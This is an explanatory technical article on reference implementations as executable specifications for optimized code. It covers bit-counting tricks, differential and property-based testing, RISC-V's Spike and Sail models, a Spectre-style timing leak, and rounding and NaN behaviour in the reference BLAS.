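# Readable reference implementations as the executable specification of optimized code

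## What a reference implementation is and how fast code is checked against it

A reference implementation is a version of a program that puts clarity and correctness before speed. Programmers treat it as the definition of what every other version must do. The version people run is optimized code whose behaviour should match the reference. Because the reference is itself a program, anyone can run it on an input to get the expected answer. Computer scientists call a specification that can be run this way an executable specification. Hardware engineers call a reference implementation of a chip's behaviour a golden model.

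Teams keep two versions because making code faster usually makes it harder to read. Fast code packs several small numbers into one machine word, visits memory in an order that suits the hardware, handles common inputs separately, or relies on an arithmetic identity that isn't written anywhere in the code. A reader has to work out why the result is still right. The problem is worst in kernels, the small, heavily used routines, such as matrix multiplication, that programmers optimize for particular hardware.

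Coding agents, AI systems that write, run and revise code over many steps with little human intervention, now produce such code too. Ye, Ghai and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Verified Optimization of Real-World Software*, gave agents 189 small functions written with correctness ahead of speed. For 156 of them, the agents produced a faster version and a machine-checked proof that it always agrees with the original. One reference searched for the longest increasing subsequence of a list by trying both to take and to skip each element, which can create 2^n branches for n elements. The agent's replacement filled in a table instead and ran more than 4,000 times faster. A person who trusts the proof can learn what the replacement computes by reading only the original search.

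That suggests a general rule for AI-written code that the agent should deliver a readable reference with its fast code, and people should review the reference. Whether they can understand the fast code by reading the reference depends on how well they can establish that the two agree.

### Counting bits, slowly and quickly

A small function shows the whole arrangement. Given a 32-bit word, it must return how many of the bits are 1. The reference looks at each bit in turn:

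```c
int count_ref(uint32_t x) {
    int count = 0;
    for (int i = 0; i < 32; i++)
        if ((x >> i) & 1)
            count = count + 1;
    return count;
}
```

The expression in the middle shifts the word right by `i` places and keeps the last bit. Galois' *First Example*, a tutorial for a program-verification tool, uses a loop much like this one as its executable specification. The fast version has no loop:

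```c
int count_fast(uint32_t x) {
    uint32_t u = x - ((x >> 1) & 0x55555555);
    uint32_t v = (u & 0x33333333) + ((u >> 2) & 0x33333333);
    uint32_t w = (v + (v >> 4)) & 0x0F0F0F0F;
    return (w * 0x01010101) >> 24;
}
```

Anderson (1997) counts 12 operations for this method in *Bit Twiddling Hacks*, a public collection of such tricks, and recommends it as the best for 32-bit words. The programmer Brett Slatkin found the method while looking for a way to count bits. In *Cool list of bit twiddling hacks*, Slatkin (2013) compared it with a short loop from a C textbook and wrote that the loop "makes sense to me" and that the method "is insane".

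The code correctly counts the 1s in a 32-bit word. Numbers that begin with 0x are hexadecimal, so each digit stands for four bits. The first line treats the word as 16 pairs of bits. A pair with left bit a and right bit b has the value 2a + b. The shift and the mask 0x55555555 pick out a, and subtracting it leaves a + b, which is the number of 1s in the pair. The second line adds neighbouring pairs, and the third adds neighbouring groups of four, so each of the four bytes holds its own count. Multiplying by 0x01010101 adds the word to copies of itself shifted by 8, 16 and 24 bits. The leftmost byte then holds the sum of all four bytes, and the final shift moves it to the right-hand end.

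Take the word 0x00000DB7, whose lower half is 0000 1101 1011 0111 in binary. Counting positions from the right, starting at 0, the reference finds a 1 at positions 0, 1, 2, 4, 5, 7, 8, 10 and 11 and returns 9. The fast version gets there like this:

| Step | Word (hexadecimal) | What the fields hold |
|---|---|---|
| Input | 00000DB7 | single bits |
| Line 1 | 00000966 | lower eight pairs: 0, 0, 2, 1, 1, 2, 1, 2 |
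| Line 2 | 00000333 | lower four groups of four: 0, 3, 3, 3 |
| Line 3 | 00000306 | lower two bytes: 3, 6 |
| Multiplication | 09090906 | leftmost byte: 9 |
| Final shift | 00000009 | the answer |

A programmer might assume that the bit count of a 32-bit word fits in five bits and add `& 0x1F` to the last line, which keeps only the low five bits of the result. But the count can be anything from 0 to 32, and 32 needs a sixth bit. The altered function therefore returns 0 for the word made entirely of 1s and the right answer for every other word. The mistake is plausible because the correct six-bit mask, `0x3F`, differs by only one digit. Galois also reproduces a version from the book *Hacker's Delight* that ends with the correct mask.

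### What decides that an output is right

In software testing, an oracle is whatever decides whether an output is right. Barr, Harman and colleagues, in *The Oracle Problem in Software Testing*, trace the term to a 1978 work by William Howden. They distinguish practical oracles from the "ground truth", an imaginary oracle that is always right, and note that without an automatic oracle a person has to judge every output. The loop can check the results for millions of words, far more than a person could, but it is still a practical oracle and can be wrong. If its author had written `i < 31`, it would give the wrong count for half of all words, and each disagreement would look at first like a fault in the fast version.

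The English sentence "return the number of bits that are 1" is also a good specification for this function, but nobody can run it, and longer prose tends to be ambiguous. *Bootstrapping Coding Agents* (2026), which works from a 926-word prose specification of a coding agent, recommends giving such a text to two engineers or two language models separately and comparing their programs. The text needs fixing wherever the programs behave differently.

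A running program removes that ambiguity. In the experiment in *Building to the Test* (2026), a coding agent received a working data table and had to rebuild it in a different web framework, and correct behaviour meant whatever the original did. But unlike a prose specification, which can deliberately leave a case open, a program does something on every input, including inputs its author had no opinion about. A reference implementation therefore specifies accidental behaviour as well as intended behaviour.

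A list of test cases is also precise, but only for the inputs it contains. Galois's hand-picked list for the bit counter has five: zero, three, the all-ones word and the two words with alternating bits. It catches the five-bit error because it includes extreme inputs. It misses another faulty version in the same tutorial, which is wrong only for the word 0xDEADBEEF, where it returns 22 instead of 24.

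### Letting a machine choose the inputs

In differential testing, a program generates inputs, runs both the reference and the fast code on each one, and treats any disagreement as a sign of an error in at least one of them. Nobody has to write down the expected answers, because the reference supplies them. *Differential Testing for Software* (McKeeman, 1998) describes the method's use on C compilers at the computer maker DIGITAL. The testers generated random C programs, compiled each one with several compilers and compared how the results behaved. Most of the work went into producing good inputs. Random characters exercised only the outermost layer of a compiler. To reach the deeper parts, the generated programs had to follow C's grammar, then its type rules, then its other rules. When the results disagreed, another tool deleted and simplified pieces of the program for as long as the disagreement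 persisted, typically cutting 500 or 600 lines to a few. The method exposed new compiler bugs every day it was used, most of them in the compilers that DIGITAL was using for comparison.

None of the compilers McKeeman compared defined C, so when they disagreed, an engineer still had to find out which one was wrong, or whether any was, since the C standard leaves some results up to the compiler. For *Perception and Practices of Differential Testing*, Gulzar, Zhu and Han surveyed 117 engineers at Google and found that most used a version already in production, or one marked as known to be good, as the baseline for a modified one. That protects existing behaviour without requiring anyone to understand it. Differential testing works even if both programs are unreadable. Calling one of them the reference decides which answer counts, but a person can judge whether that answer should count only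 if the reference is clear.

The comparison also needs a rule for what counts as agreement. Bit counts are whole numbers, so the two versions can be bit-exact, meaning identical in every bit of output. Arithmetic with fractions is harder to compare, because a computer rounds after each operation and a fast version that adds numbers in a different order may round differently. McKeeman's team avoided this problem by printing only a few significant digits.

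Random inputs can also test code without a reference. In property-based testing, which Claessen and Hughes's *QuickCheck* brought to Haskell programs, the programmer states a property and a tool checks it on many generated inputs. For the bit counter, the counts for a word and for the same word with every bit flipped must add up to 32. This property is easy to state, but a function that always returns 16 also satisfies it.

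Agreement with the reference is also a property, and a far more demanding one. *How to Specify It!* (Hughes, 2020) measured the difference by testing a binary search tree, a structure for storing and finding values, with several planted bugs. Properties that compared the tree with a plain sorted list, which Hughes calls a kind of reference implementation, needed an average of 5.8 random tests to expose a bug. Properties relating two calls to each other needed an average of 56, and conditions on the result of a single call needed 77. These figures come from one small example, but the reason for the difference is general. The list supplies the complete answer, while a weaker property constrains only part of it. Hughes also warns against test code that merely repeats the implementation, since it takes as much work to write and may repeat the same misconceptions. The bit-counting loop avoids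 this by using a different and much simpler method.

Testers judge how thorough their inputs are by coverage, a measure of how much of the code, or of its possible states, the tests have exercised. Its simplest form is the share of statements that ran at least once. This is nearly useless for the bit counter, because the fast version has no branches and any single test reaches 100% coverage, even if it misses the five-bit error. Coverage would help with the 0xDEADBEEF error, which sits behind an `if`, because the report would show a statement that no test had reached. Mutation testing is a more thorough check that deliberately breaks one instruction at a time to see whether any test fails. The five-bit mask is one such mutation, and a test suite made only of random words would almost certainly miss it.

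### How often random tests miss a rare error

Suppose an error affects a fraction p of all inputs, and a tester draws n inputs independently and uniformly at random. Each draw misses the error with probability 1 − p, so all n draws miss it with probability (1 − p)^n. For small p, this is approximately e^(−pn).

The five-bit error affects one word in 2^32, or about 4.3 billion. The chance that n random tests all miss it is (1 − p)^n, where p = 2^−32, so a million tests miss it about 99.98% of the time. Catching it with 95% probability takes n ≈ 3/p, or about 1.3 × 10^10 tests. That is three times as many as trying every word once, because random draws repeat. Errors this rare do occur in practice, and programmers have found a carry bug with the same one-in-2^32 odds in hand-written cryptographic assembly. Random testing works well for more common errors. If one input in a thousand triggers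 the fault, 3,000 tests reach the same 95%.

The formula also assumes that every input is equally likely to be drawn. Galois's sample test takes its 100,000 inputs from C's standard `rand` function, which never returns a negative number. With 32-bit integers, the leftmost bit of every word it tests is therefore 0, so it would never test the all-ones word or 0xDEADBEEF, however many inputs it drew.

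If a function takes one 32-bit argument, it can be tested on every possible input, which Galois says takes about 20 seconds. Each extra bit doubles the time, so at the same speed a 64-bit argument, or a pair of 32-bit ones, would take some 2,700 years. In *On the reliability of programs*, Dijkstra gave the example of a machine that multiplied 27-bit numbers. At 2^14 multiplications a second, testing all 2^54 products would take 30,000 years. Faster computers shorten that time, but exhaustive testing is still impractical for most programs because their inputs are far longer than 54 bits.

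A proof can cover every input without running the code on each one. Galois's verification tool replaces the input with a symbol, works out what each function computes from that symbol, and checks that the two results are equal for every possible value. This takes about a second for the bit counter. For the version that fails on a single word, the tool returns that word, 0xDEADBEEF, as the counterexample. The tool cannot easily handle loops whose number of iterations depends on the input, and harder programs need specialists and much more time. The reference is still necessary because the proof shows only that the fast version equals the loop, and someone still has to see that the loop counts bits.

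### The argument for reading only the reference

Reviewing the reference in place of the fast version rests on an argument with four premises:

1. The reference is readable.
2. Someone competent reads it.
3. It covers everything that matters.
4. The fast version really matches it.

If all four hold, the reader knows what the fast version does without having read it. Each needs its own evidence, and the methods above provide evidence almost entirely about whether the fast version matches the reference. If nobody can follow the reference, even a perfect proof that the two are equal doesn't help people understand the fast version.

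A loop of a few lines is easy to accept as readable, but a whole system is harder. Dijkstra wanted a program to stay within the programmer's "intellectual grip". When there are two versions, the fast one no longer has to meet that demand, but the reference does, which normally means using the simplest algorithm, however slow. One task in *Vero* (2026), a test of whether AI agents can build formally verified software, supplied a 409-line algorithm for finding a minimum-cost assignment. Agents that were free to write their own version used 164 lines that tried every arrangement and kept the lowest-cost one. Across five such substitutions, the agents proved all 250 required statements about their own code, but only 201 about the supplied code. The audit looked only at cases where free choice had made the difference between full and partial success, so the gap isn't an average across all tasks.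 It still shows that a simpler algorithm can greatly reduce the reasoning required, at least for a machine.

Comparing outputs cannot establish whether anyone competent reads the reference. Public availability is weak evidence of careful reading. According to Anderson, thousands of people had read the collection of bit tricks by May 2005. That month the computer scientist Randal Bryant, who tested almost all of it with a verification system, pointed out that one routine used the wrong table and failed on a very simple input.

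Checking fast code against a reference assumes that the reference specifies all the behaviour that matters, and this is the assumption that is easiest to miss in a clean example. The bit-counting loop specifies only the returned number. It does not require the fast version to be fast, although speed was the only reason to write that version. Ye and colleagues likewise measured speed separately from their proofs, and they left out functions that read files or use a network because their method could not express such effects as part of a function's result. The comparison does not check behaviour that the reference omits, so a programmer or an agent can change that behaviour without causing a disagreement.

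## Processor design: the Spike and Sail models of RISC-V

Processor designers rely heavily on reference implementations because they cannot rewire a chip after it is made. The instruction set defines a processor's correct behaviour by specifying the operations available to software and the exact effect of each. RISC-V is an instruction set that anyone may implement freely, and the industry body RISC-V International publishes its manuals.

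An instruction set describes a simple machine with a memory, registers that each hold one number, and a program counter that holds the address of the current instruction. The machine completes each instruction before starting the next. If it cannot carry out an instruction, for example because the instruction is illegal, it takes a trap, which means it jumps to a routine that handles the problem.

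Spike and Sail model instructions one at a time, but fast processors overlap them. A five-stage pipeline has up to five instructions in progress at once, fetching one while it decodes another and executes a third. An instruction may need a result that the one ahead of it has not yet written to a register, so extra wiring passes the result directly between stages. At a branch, the processor predicts which way the program will go and cancels the instructions it started if the prediction was wrong. An out-of-order processor can also execute an instruction before earlier ones have finished if its inputs are ready.

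*Functional Verification for Agile Processor Development* (Xu, Yu and colleagues, 2023) gives sizes for two RISC-V cores, the five-stage NutShell and the fast, out-of-order XiangShan. To simulate a design before manufacture, a tool translates it into C++, producing 58,800 lines for NutShell and 15.2 million for XiangShan. Because this code is generated, the counts overstate how much a designer has to read, but both cores must behave like the same simple machine.

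### Comparing a core with Spike, one instruction at a time

The simple machine is usually Spike, a C++ program that executes RISC-V instructions without modelling a pipeline. The project's page, *Spike RISC-V ISA Simulator*, says the name comes from the golden spike that marked the completion of the US transcontinental railway. To add an instruction, a programmer describes its effect in a small file and registers its binary encoding. *The RISC-V ISA Simulator (Spike)*, in the manual for the chip-building toolkit Chipyard, calls Spike the golden reference. Engineers check new cores against it, including some recently designed by AI agents.

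lowRISC's *Co-simulation System* describes how a simulation of Ibex, a small open-source core, runs the same program in lockstep with a copy of Spike. Whenever Ibex completes an instruction, the testbench passes the program counter, the register that the instruction wrote, the value written, and whether the instruction trapped to a function called `step`. The function advances Spike by one instruction and checks that Spike executed the same instruction with the same result. The testbench also reports each data access that Ibex makes to memory, and `step` checks Spike's accesses against those.

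Here are three instructions for a 32-bit core. Register x0 always holds zero. Before the instructions run, x5 holds 3 and x8 holds the address 0x2000.

| Program counter | Instruction | Effect that core and model must agree on |
|---|---|---|
| 0x1000 | `addi x5, x0, 12` | x5 becomes 12 |
| 0x1004 | `add x6, x5, x5` | x6 becomes 24 |
| 0x1008 | `sw x6, 0(x8)` | memory at 0x2000 becomes 24; no register changes |

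In a five-stage pipeline, the `add` reads x5 before the `addi` has written it, so a wire has to carry the 12 directly to the `add`. If a designer forgot that wire, the `add` would read the old value, 3, and put 6 in x6. Spike computes 24, so `step` would report an error at 0x1004. A test that checked only the program's final output might show the error thousands of instructions later, or never, if another instruction overwrote the 6 before it affected the output.

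Suppose instead that the wiring works but the memory returns an error for the store. Ibex traps at 0x1008. The test program has already passed this error to Spike, so Spike should trap on the same instruction, and the `step` function checks that it does. The next call to `step` should be for the first instruction of the trap handler.

The forgotten wire would cause no error if a few unrelated instructions separated the `addi` from the `add`, so the choice of test programs matters. lowRISC's *Verification Overview* describes feeding Ibex random programs while randomizing memory delays, memory errors, interrupts and debug requests. Ibex has too many configurations for lowRISC to verify them all, so testing concentrates on a few supported ones.

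### Disagreements that the standard allows

Some mismatches are not errors. An interrupt, such as a signal from a timer, can arrive at any time, and the RISC-V standard does not specify which instruction it must interrupt. Xu and colleagues note that a five-stage core usually handles an interrupt at the instruction being decoded, XiangShan at the oldest instruction it can safely interrupt, and a simulator without a pipeline at the next unfinished instruction. A comparison that ignores these differences would wrongly report an error in either core.

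Their tool, DiffTest, therefore contains rules for legal differences. Some are fixed settings, including at least 120 for one group of control registers. Others depend on what the core has just done. For example, when an operating system has just changed its table of memory addresses, a core may look up an address before the change has reached memory and raise a page fault (a trap for an invalid address). The reference uses the new table and raises no fault. DiffTest then makes the reference raise the fault too, and continues comparing.

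Rules like this let one simple reference check many cores, but they also weaken the check because the core under test supplies part of the expected answer. If a rule is too permissive, a real fault can pass as a legal difference. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that adding rules raises confidence but never guarantees correctness.

Checking a processor against Spike is harder when several cores share memory. RISC-V lets the cores observe one another's writes in different orders, within limits, but Spike performs all memory operations in a single order, so one run gives only one of the permitted outcomes. DiffTest therefore records the writes that reach shared memory. When a core loads a value that differs from the reference's, DiffTest checks whether another core could have written it.

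### Fifty-one bugs, eighteen of them in the reference

Xu and colleagues also measured what such a comparison can find, using their test generator, XFUZZ. It starts from existing test programs and randomly changes the contents of memory. It uses coverage of the hardware design, such as which instructions and internal selections the tests exercised, to choose which inputs to change further. A comparable tool from Google uses coverage of the C++ simulation instead.

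XFUZZ found 33 bugs in NutShell that the Google tool missed. NutShell could already boot Debian Linux and run a standard set of demanding benchmark programs, so ordinary software had not exposed them. Most of the 13 that the paper lists concern control registers and access permissions. One bug left a bit switched on after a return to less privileged code. That bit makes loads and stores use another privilege level's access rights. Another bug let software use control registers that should not exist on a 64-bit core. Well-behaved programs rarely trigger these bugs, but an attacker might look for them.

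The same campaign found 51 bugs in all, 18 of them in the reference model. Comparing the core with the model cannot reveal a mistake they share, so these counts don't indicate how many shared mistakes remained.

DiffTest detected a harder bug in XiangShan after two simulated cores had been running the database program Redis for more than 168 hours. Requests going in opposite directions between two adjacent caches had overlapped, and one cache then passed the wrong data upward. The engineers had kept recent snapshots of the simulation, so they could replay the last 30,800 clock cycles in three minutes instead of waiting another week.

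Most of the waiting came from simulating the chip. XiangShan's simulation ran at 3,300 clock cycles per second in the paper's speed test, while Spike ran at 170 million instructions per second in a comparison in *GVSoC* (2022). The figures are in different units and come from different computers, but the gap is large enough to show that a slow, clear reference doesn't have to slow this kind of testing much.

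### Sail-RISC-V, a specification that also runs

Spike became the reference through use, whereas Sail-RISC-V began as a formal specification. Prashanth Mundkur wrote the original version at the research institute SRI International, and others, especially at the University of Cambridge, developed it further. RISC-V International has adopted it. The model is written in Sail, a language made only for describing instruction sets. *The Sail ISA specification language* compares Sail to the informal pseudocode in vendors' manuals, except that a tool can check Sail definitions. For example, the tool rejects a definition that mixes up numbers of different bit lengths.

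RISC-V International's *Formal Specification of the RISC-V ISA* defines `addi`, the first instruction in the table above, together with five relatives. Reduced to `addi` alone, the definition comes down to two lines of Sail:

```
let immext = sign_extend(imm);
X(rd) = X(rs1) + immext
```

The instruction reads register `X(rs1)` and writes register `X(rd)`. The constant `imm` has 12 bits, and the first line widens it to the register's width while keeping its sign. The second line adds it to the value in `X(rs1)`. The related instructions differ only in that last step. For example, `slti` gives 1 if the register is less than the constant, treating both as signed numbers, and 0 otherwise, while `andi` takes the bitwise AND of the two.

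A separate line links the instruction to its binary code. It joins the constant, the source register, three bits for the operation, the destination register and a fixed seven-bit ending. For `addi x5, x0, 12` the pieces are 000000001100, 00000, 000, 00101 and 0010011, which together make 0x00C00293. The same line defines both encoding and decoding, so the two cannot become inconsistent.

A programmer can follow this definition after a short explanation. The definition of `sret`, which returns from a trap, is harder to follow because it depends on the current privilege level and a control register, and it calls functions defined elsewhere. The whole model covers more than 100 named extensions of RISC-V, from 16-bit short forms of common instructions to vector arithmetic and encryption. A reader can learn what one addition does from a few lines, but must understand a large, configurable program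 to learn what the operating system can do.

Because Sail has a precise meaning, tools can turn the text into other things:

- an emulator that runs RISC-V programs and can boot Linux
- passages for the instruction manual
- definitions for the proof assistants Isabelle, Rocq and Lean, so that people can prove statements about the instruction set
- reports of which branches of the specification a set of tests has reached

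A version for formal hardware verification is in progress. All of these come from one text, so people don't have to keep separate descriptions consistent by hand.

The C emulator generated from the Sail model has been slow. In PyPy's *RPython-based emulator speeds up RISC-V simulation over 15x* (2023), it took 35 minutes to boot Linux, compared with 2 minutes for Pydrofoil, a different translator for the same specification. By the 2025 ECOOP programming conference, the Pydrofoil team had reported speedups of more than 230 times over the C emulator on its benchmarks. The team optimized the translator, so nobody had to rewrite the specification for speed. These figures predate version 0.10 of the model, which switched to generated C++ in February 2026, according to RISC-V International's *RISC-V Tech Journal*.

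Version 0.11 followed in April. *Release notes for version 0.11* (Mundkur, 2026) lists several new settings, including what happens when software writes a reserved value to certain control registers. The standard leaves such choices to the chip designer, and Sail-RISC-V puts many of them in a configuration file that the user sets to match the chip under test.

### Who reads the Sail text

Even after Sail-RISC-V was officially adopted, one respondent in RISC-V International's *RISC-V SAIL and ACT Survey Summary* (2024) reported using Spike as the human-readable reference because the manual lacked enough pseudocode. The respondent thought Sail code could fill that role if the model covered the whole architecture. Another found it difficult to hire people who could write Sail, and a third complained of major bugs that had gone unfixed for years. These few anonymous comments may not be typical,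 but they show that readers can prefer a C++ simulator to a specification designed for clarity when the simulator is more complete and uses a language they already know.

The model has improved since then. *2025-12-03 TSC Meeting* (2025), the minutes of RISC-V International's technical steering committee, records 17 new extensions in a year and a fall in the backlog of proposed changes from 57 to 27. Large parts of the hypervisor and debugging features were still to come. The committee also discussed putting the Sail code into online documentation to make it easier to use.

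### The two references disagree about vectors

By 2026, RISC-V had two programs that were candidates for the golden model. In June of that year, Schlägl, Ruep and Große presented *Sail-RISC-V and Spike for RISC-V Vector*, a direct comparison of the two on the vector extension, whose instructions work on many numbers at once. The extension is a demanding test because the meaning of an instruction depends on settings that a running program can change, such as the width of each number and how many registers act as a group. These settings also determine whether an instruction is legal.

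They generated four test sets, two for 32-bit and two for 64-bit processors. Two of the sets contained only valid instruction sequences and had 85,338 test cases in total. The other two also included invalid sequences and had 76,955 cases in total. Each set reached more than 94% coverage on an existing measure of vector behaviour. They ran every case on both models and compared the registers, control registers and number of traps afterwards. When the results differed, their tool shortened the test and isolated the instruction responsible.

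On valid sequences, the models differed in 194 cases, or 0.23%. With invalid sequences included, they differed in 2,868 cases, or 3.73%.

| Spike | Sail-RISC-V | Valid only | With invalid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rejects the instruction | Executes it | 0 | 1,803 |
| Rejects the instruction | Stops with an internal error | 0 | 1,038 |
| Executes it | Executes it with a different result | 191 | 16 |
| Executes it | Stops with an internal error | 3 | 11 |

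Nearly all the disagreements in the mixed sets concern instructions that Spike rejected. In 1,803 cases, Sail-RISC-V treated the instruction as legal. Schlägl and colleagues suspect that Sail-RISC-V is missing checks, partly because Spike's vector code is older and more mature. Their guess is reasonable, but they did not check each case against the standard. The 1,038 internal errors are plainly faults, because a processor should trap on an illegal instruction and Sail-RISC-V stopped instead.

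The last row comes from one instruction, `vrgatherei16.vv`, which rearranges the elements of a vector. Sail-RISC-V rejected groups of registers that the vector standard allows. The researchers read the standard and confirmed that Spike was right. They also confirmed a bug in Sail-RISC-V's unsigned saturating subtraction. This operation returns 0 when the true answer would be negative, as in 3 − 5, and must set a flag when it does so, but Sail-RISC-V did not set the flag.

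The remaining differences came from `vfredusum` and `vfwredusum`, which add up the floating-point numbers in a vector, so rounding makes the result depend on the order. In 32-bit arithmetic, (16,777,216 + 1) + 1 gives 16,777,216, because each added 1 is lost to rounding. Adding the two 1s first gives 16,777,218. The "u" in the names stands for "unordered", and the standard leaves the order to the processor's designer. Spike and Sail-RISC-V used different orders, and both were correct. A designer who required bit-exact agreement with either model would therefore reject correct chips.

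The number of disagreements is a poor guide to the number of bugs, because all 207 differences in results came from four instructions, and one missing check could account for hundreds of the wrongly accepted instructions. The comparison is more useful for showing where the bugs are. Most of Sail-RISC-V's problems were with instructions that a compiler would never produce, so a test suite of ordinary programs would have missed them.

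### The English manual has the last word

When the two models disagree, neither is authoritative. Schlägl and colleagues checked the written standard and found that Spike was correct on `vrgatherei16.vv` and that both answers were allowed for the unordered sum. The Unified Database, a third machine-readable description, is not authoritative either. The minutes of RISC-V International's *2025-10-01 TSC Meeting* (2025) record that the manuals remain the authoritative text.

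The English manual defines RISC-V, and the executable specification is a working version of that definition. Because the manual is in English, it can leave a choice open, as it does for the unordered sum, but its ambiguous passages need clarifying. At the December meeting, the steering committee noted inconsistencies between Sail-RISC-V and the official compatibility tests, then discussed how to track such clarifications and carry them into both.

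People turn to the manual mainly when the models disagree. If Spike and Sail-RISC-V contain the same misreading of a sentence in the manual, comparing them will not reveal the error. Two independently written references reduce this risk but do not remove it. They also double the maintenance. The committee spent part of the same meeting debating which golden model its members need and whether Sail should be one component of a larger set of tools.

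### Secrets that leak through timing

The comparisons so far cover only behaviour that the instruction set defines. The instruction set mostly does not define how long an instruction takes or what a processor does with work it later cancels. In January 2018 researchers disclosed Spectre and Meltdown, two families of attack that exploit this gap. They affected chips from several large manufacturers, and a chip could leak secrets even if it computed the specified result of every instruction correctly.

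In one form of Spectre, a routine checks that an index lies inside an array, reads the array at that index, and uses the value to pick an entry from a second table. An attacker first calls the routine many times with valid indexes, so that the processor comes to predict that the check will succeed. The attacker then supplies an index that points outside the array, at a secret byte with the value 42. The processor wrongly predicts that the check will succeed, reads the 42 and fetches entry 42 of the table. When the check fails, the processor cancels both reads and restores the registers, but entry 42 stays in the cache, a small fast memory close to the processor. The attacker times a read of each entry, finds that entry 42 arrives sooner than the others, and so learns that the secret byte is 42.

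A lockstep comparison would not detect this leak. The cancelled reads never complete as instructions, so the test program never passes them to `step`, and the program counter, register writes, memory writes and traps all match the reference. The attacker's timing measurements would not expose the leak either. Cycle counts are hard to predict for a model without timing, so the Ibex system has the core supply its cycle counter value to the model. Reading the performance counters would cause a mismatch, so lowRISC switches off the part of a benchmark that prints them.

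Ibex does not read data speculatively, so it avoids the sequence above. It does fetch instructions speculatively, but the comparison with Spike does not check those fetches because they have no simple counterpart in Spike. A separate set of tests checks how the instruction cache handles errors.

This kind of model cannot enforce timing requirements. The RISC-V extension Zkt requires certain instructions to take the same time whatever numbers they work on, so that the timing of encryption code does not reveal its keys. Sail-RISC-V lists Zkt as supported, with the remark that it has "no impact on model". A multiplier that finished early for small numbers would violate Zkt but still pass every comparison with Sail-RISC-V.

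## Numerical libraries: the reference BLAS and the Fourier transform

Most processor instructions have one correct result, so a chip can usually match its model bit for bit. Such a match is rarely possible in numerical software, because most results depend on rounding, as RISC-V's unordered sums do. Numerical programmers have still relied on a reference implementation for decades.

The BLAS (Basic Linear Algebra Subprograms) is the standard set of routines for arithmetic on vectors and matrices, and a great deal of scientific software depends on it. Its best-known routine, DGEMM, multiplies matrices of double-precision (64-bit) numbers. It computes

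C := alpha·A·B + beta·C

where A, B and C are matrices, alpha and beta are single numbers, and the result replaces the old contents of C. The published reference code, LAPACK's *dgemm.f*, dates from February 1989. It has 380 lines of Fortran, about half of them comments that explain the arguments. LAPACK, the library that includes it, solves systems of equations and other matrix problems by calling the BLAS.

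OpenBLAS, BLIS and Intel's MKL are faster than the reference BLAS and offer the same routines with the same names and arguments. A program can switch between them without changes only if each library does what the reference does, which is how the reference became the definition. Demmel, Dongarra and colleagues (2022) wanted every library to treat invalid numbers alike. In *Proposed Consistent Exception Handling for the BLAS and LAPACK*, they planned to correct the reference code where necessary, then encourage vendors to adopt the new version and its tests.

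### The triple loop and what replaces it

In C, the textbook way to compute the formula is three nested loops:

```c
for (int i = 0; i < m; i++)
    for (int j = 0; j < n; j++) {
        double sum = 0;
        for (int l = 0; l < k; l++)
            sum = sum + A[i][l] * B[l][j];
        C[i][j] = alpha * sum + beta * C[i][j];
    }
```

Each entry of A·B combines a row of A with a column of B. For two 1,024 × 1,024 matrices, the innermost line runs about a billion times, and the processor spends much of the running time waiting for memory. C stores a matrix row by row, so each step down a column of B jumps 8,192 bytes ahead. The processor fetches 64 bytes at a time and uses only eight of them before moving to the next row.

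A fast version can do the same multiplications in a different order. Blocking cuts the matrices into small tiles that fit in the processor's cache, so each number fetched is used in many multiplications. Packing copies a tile into one continuous stretch of memory, in the order the inner loop will read it. Vector instructions then multiply and add several numbers at once, and the library divides the tiles among the processor's cores.

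Bertholon, Charguéraud and colleagues report in *OptiTrust* that, for matrices of this size on a four-core Intel laptop processor, code from the machine-learning compiler TVM ran 150 times faster than a naive program, and Intel's hand-tuned MKL ran 204 times faster. They also found that highly optimized programs are typically more than ten times as long as the simple ones they replace.

### Why the results cannot match bit for bit

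A double-precision number has 53 significant bits, so neighbouring numbers around 10^16 are 2 apart, and 10^16 + 1 rounds back to 10^16. As a result, (10^16 + 1) − 10^16 gives 0, while (10^16 − 10^16) + 1 gives 1. Blocking and vector instructions change the order of additions, so a fast library can differ from the reference without containing a mistake, and can also be more accurate.

The reference DGEMM can return different results for the same matrices, depending on how A is stored. It accepts A in ordinary form or transposed, with its rows stored as columns, and uses a separate loop for each. The loop for an ordinary A adds each product directly to C, while the loop for a transposed A totals the products first and then adds the total to C. Suppose alpha and beta are 1, an entry of C is 10^16, and the two products to be added to it are −10^16 and 1, in that order. The loop for an ordinary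 A computes (10^16 − 10^16) + 1 and returns 1. The loop for a transposed A computes −10^16 + 1, which rounds to −10^16, then adds 10^16 and returns 0. A tester who required bit-identical results would have to choose which loop defines DGEMM.

Testers of numerical libraries instead check that the error stays within a bound. If a program adds k products in any order, and nothing overflows or underflows, the rounding error is at most about

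k · 2^−53 · (|a₁b₁| + |a₂b₂| + … + |aₖbₖ|)

For a thousand products of numbers between 0 and 1, the allowed error is at most about 10^−10. A fast version that skipped one product would usually be wrong by far more, so the test would catch it. For the three terms 10^16, −10^16 and 1, which sum to 1, the allowed error is about 6.7, so a wrong answer of 5 would pass. The allowed error doubles if the tester compares with the reference's rounded answer instead of the exact one. Anyone checking numerical code, including GPU code written by AI, has to choose both the tolerance and inputs for which that tolerance is small enough to reveal mistakes.

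Tests can avoid this difficulty by using small whole numbers as inputs. If every partial sum stays below 2^53, nothing rounds, and every order of summation gives the same bits. Such a test is good at finding misplaced elements but doesn't test rounding. Libraries can also make their results reproducible. Demmel and colleagues mention summation methods that give the same bits regardless of summation order but run several times slower, and an MKL mode that fixes the order of execution.

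### How shortcuts became part of the definition

Floating-point arithmetic has special values for results that are not ordinary numbers. Inf stands for infinity and appears when a result is too large to store. NaN, "not a number", is the result of operations such as 0/0. Arithmetic on a NaN gives another NaN, even when it is multiplied by 0. This is useful because an invalid value early in a calculation normally shows up in the final answer.

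The triple loop above breaks a rule of DGEMM. When beta is 0, the reference never reads the old contents of C, and according to its comments, callers need not set C beforehand. If C happens to contain a NaN, the loop computes 0 × NaN and returns NaN. The loop follows the formula exactly, so a reviewer who checked it only against the formula would miss the error.

When alpha is 0, the reference likewise ignores A and B, so a NaN in either doesn't reach the result. The comments on alpha don't mention this, so a reader can learn it only from the code. Demmel and colleagues treat it as the behaviour callers expect. They also point out that SCAL, the BLAS routine that multiplies a vector by alpha, has no such shortcut.

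Skipping a multiplication when one factor is 0, as some reference routines do, is harder to defend, although it saves time and changes nothing for ordinary numbers. SYR adds alpha·x·xᵀ to a symmetric matrix, and the caller chooses whether to update the upper or the lower half. If x is (0, NaN), the off-diagonal entry should become NaN in either half. But SYR skips any column whose entry in x is 0, so the off-diagonal entry becomes NaN in the upper half, where it is in the second column, and keeps its old value in the lower half, where it is in the first.

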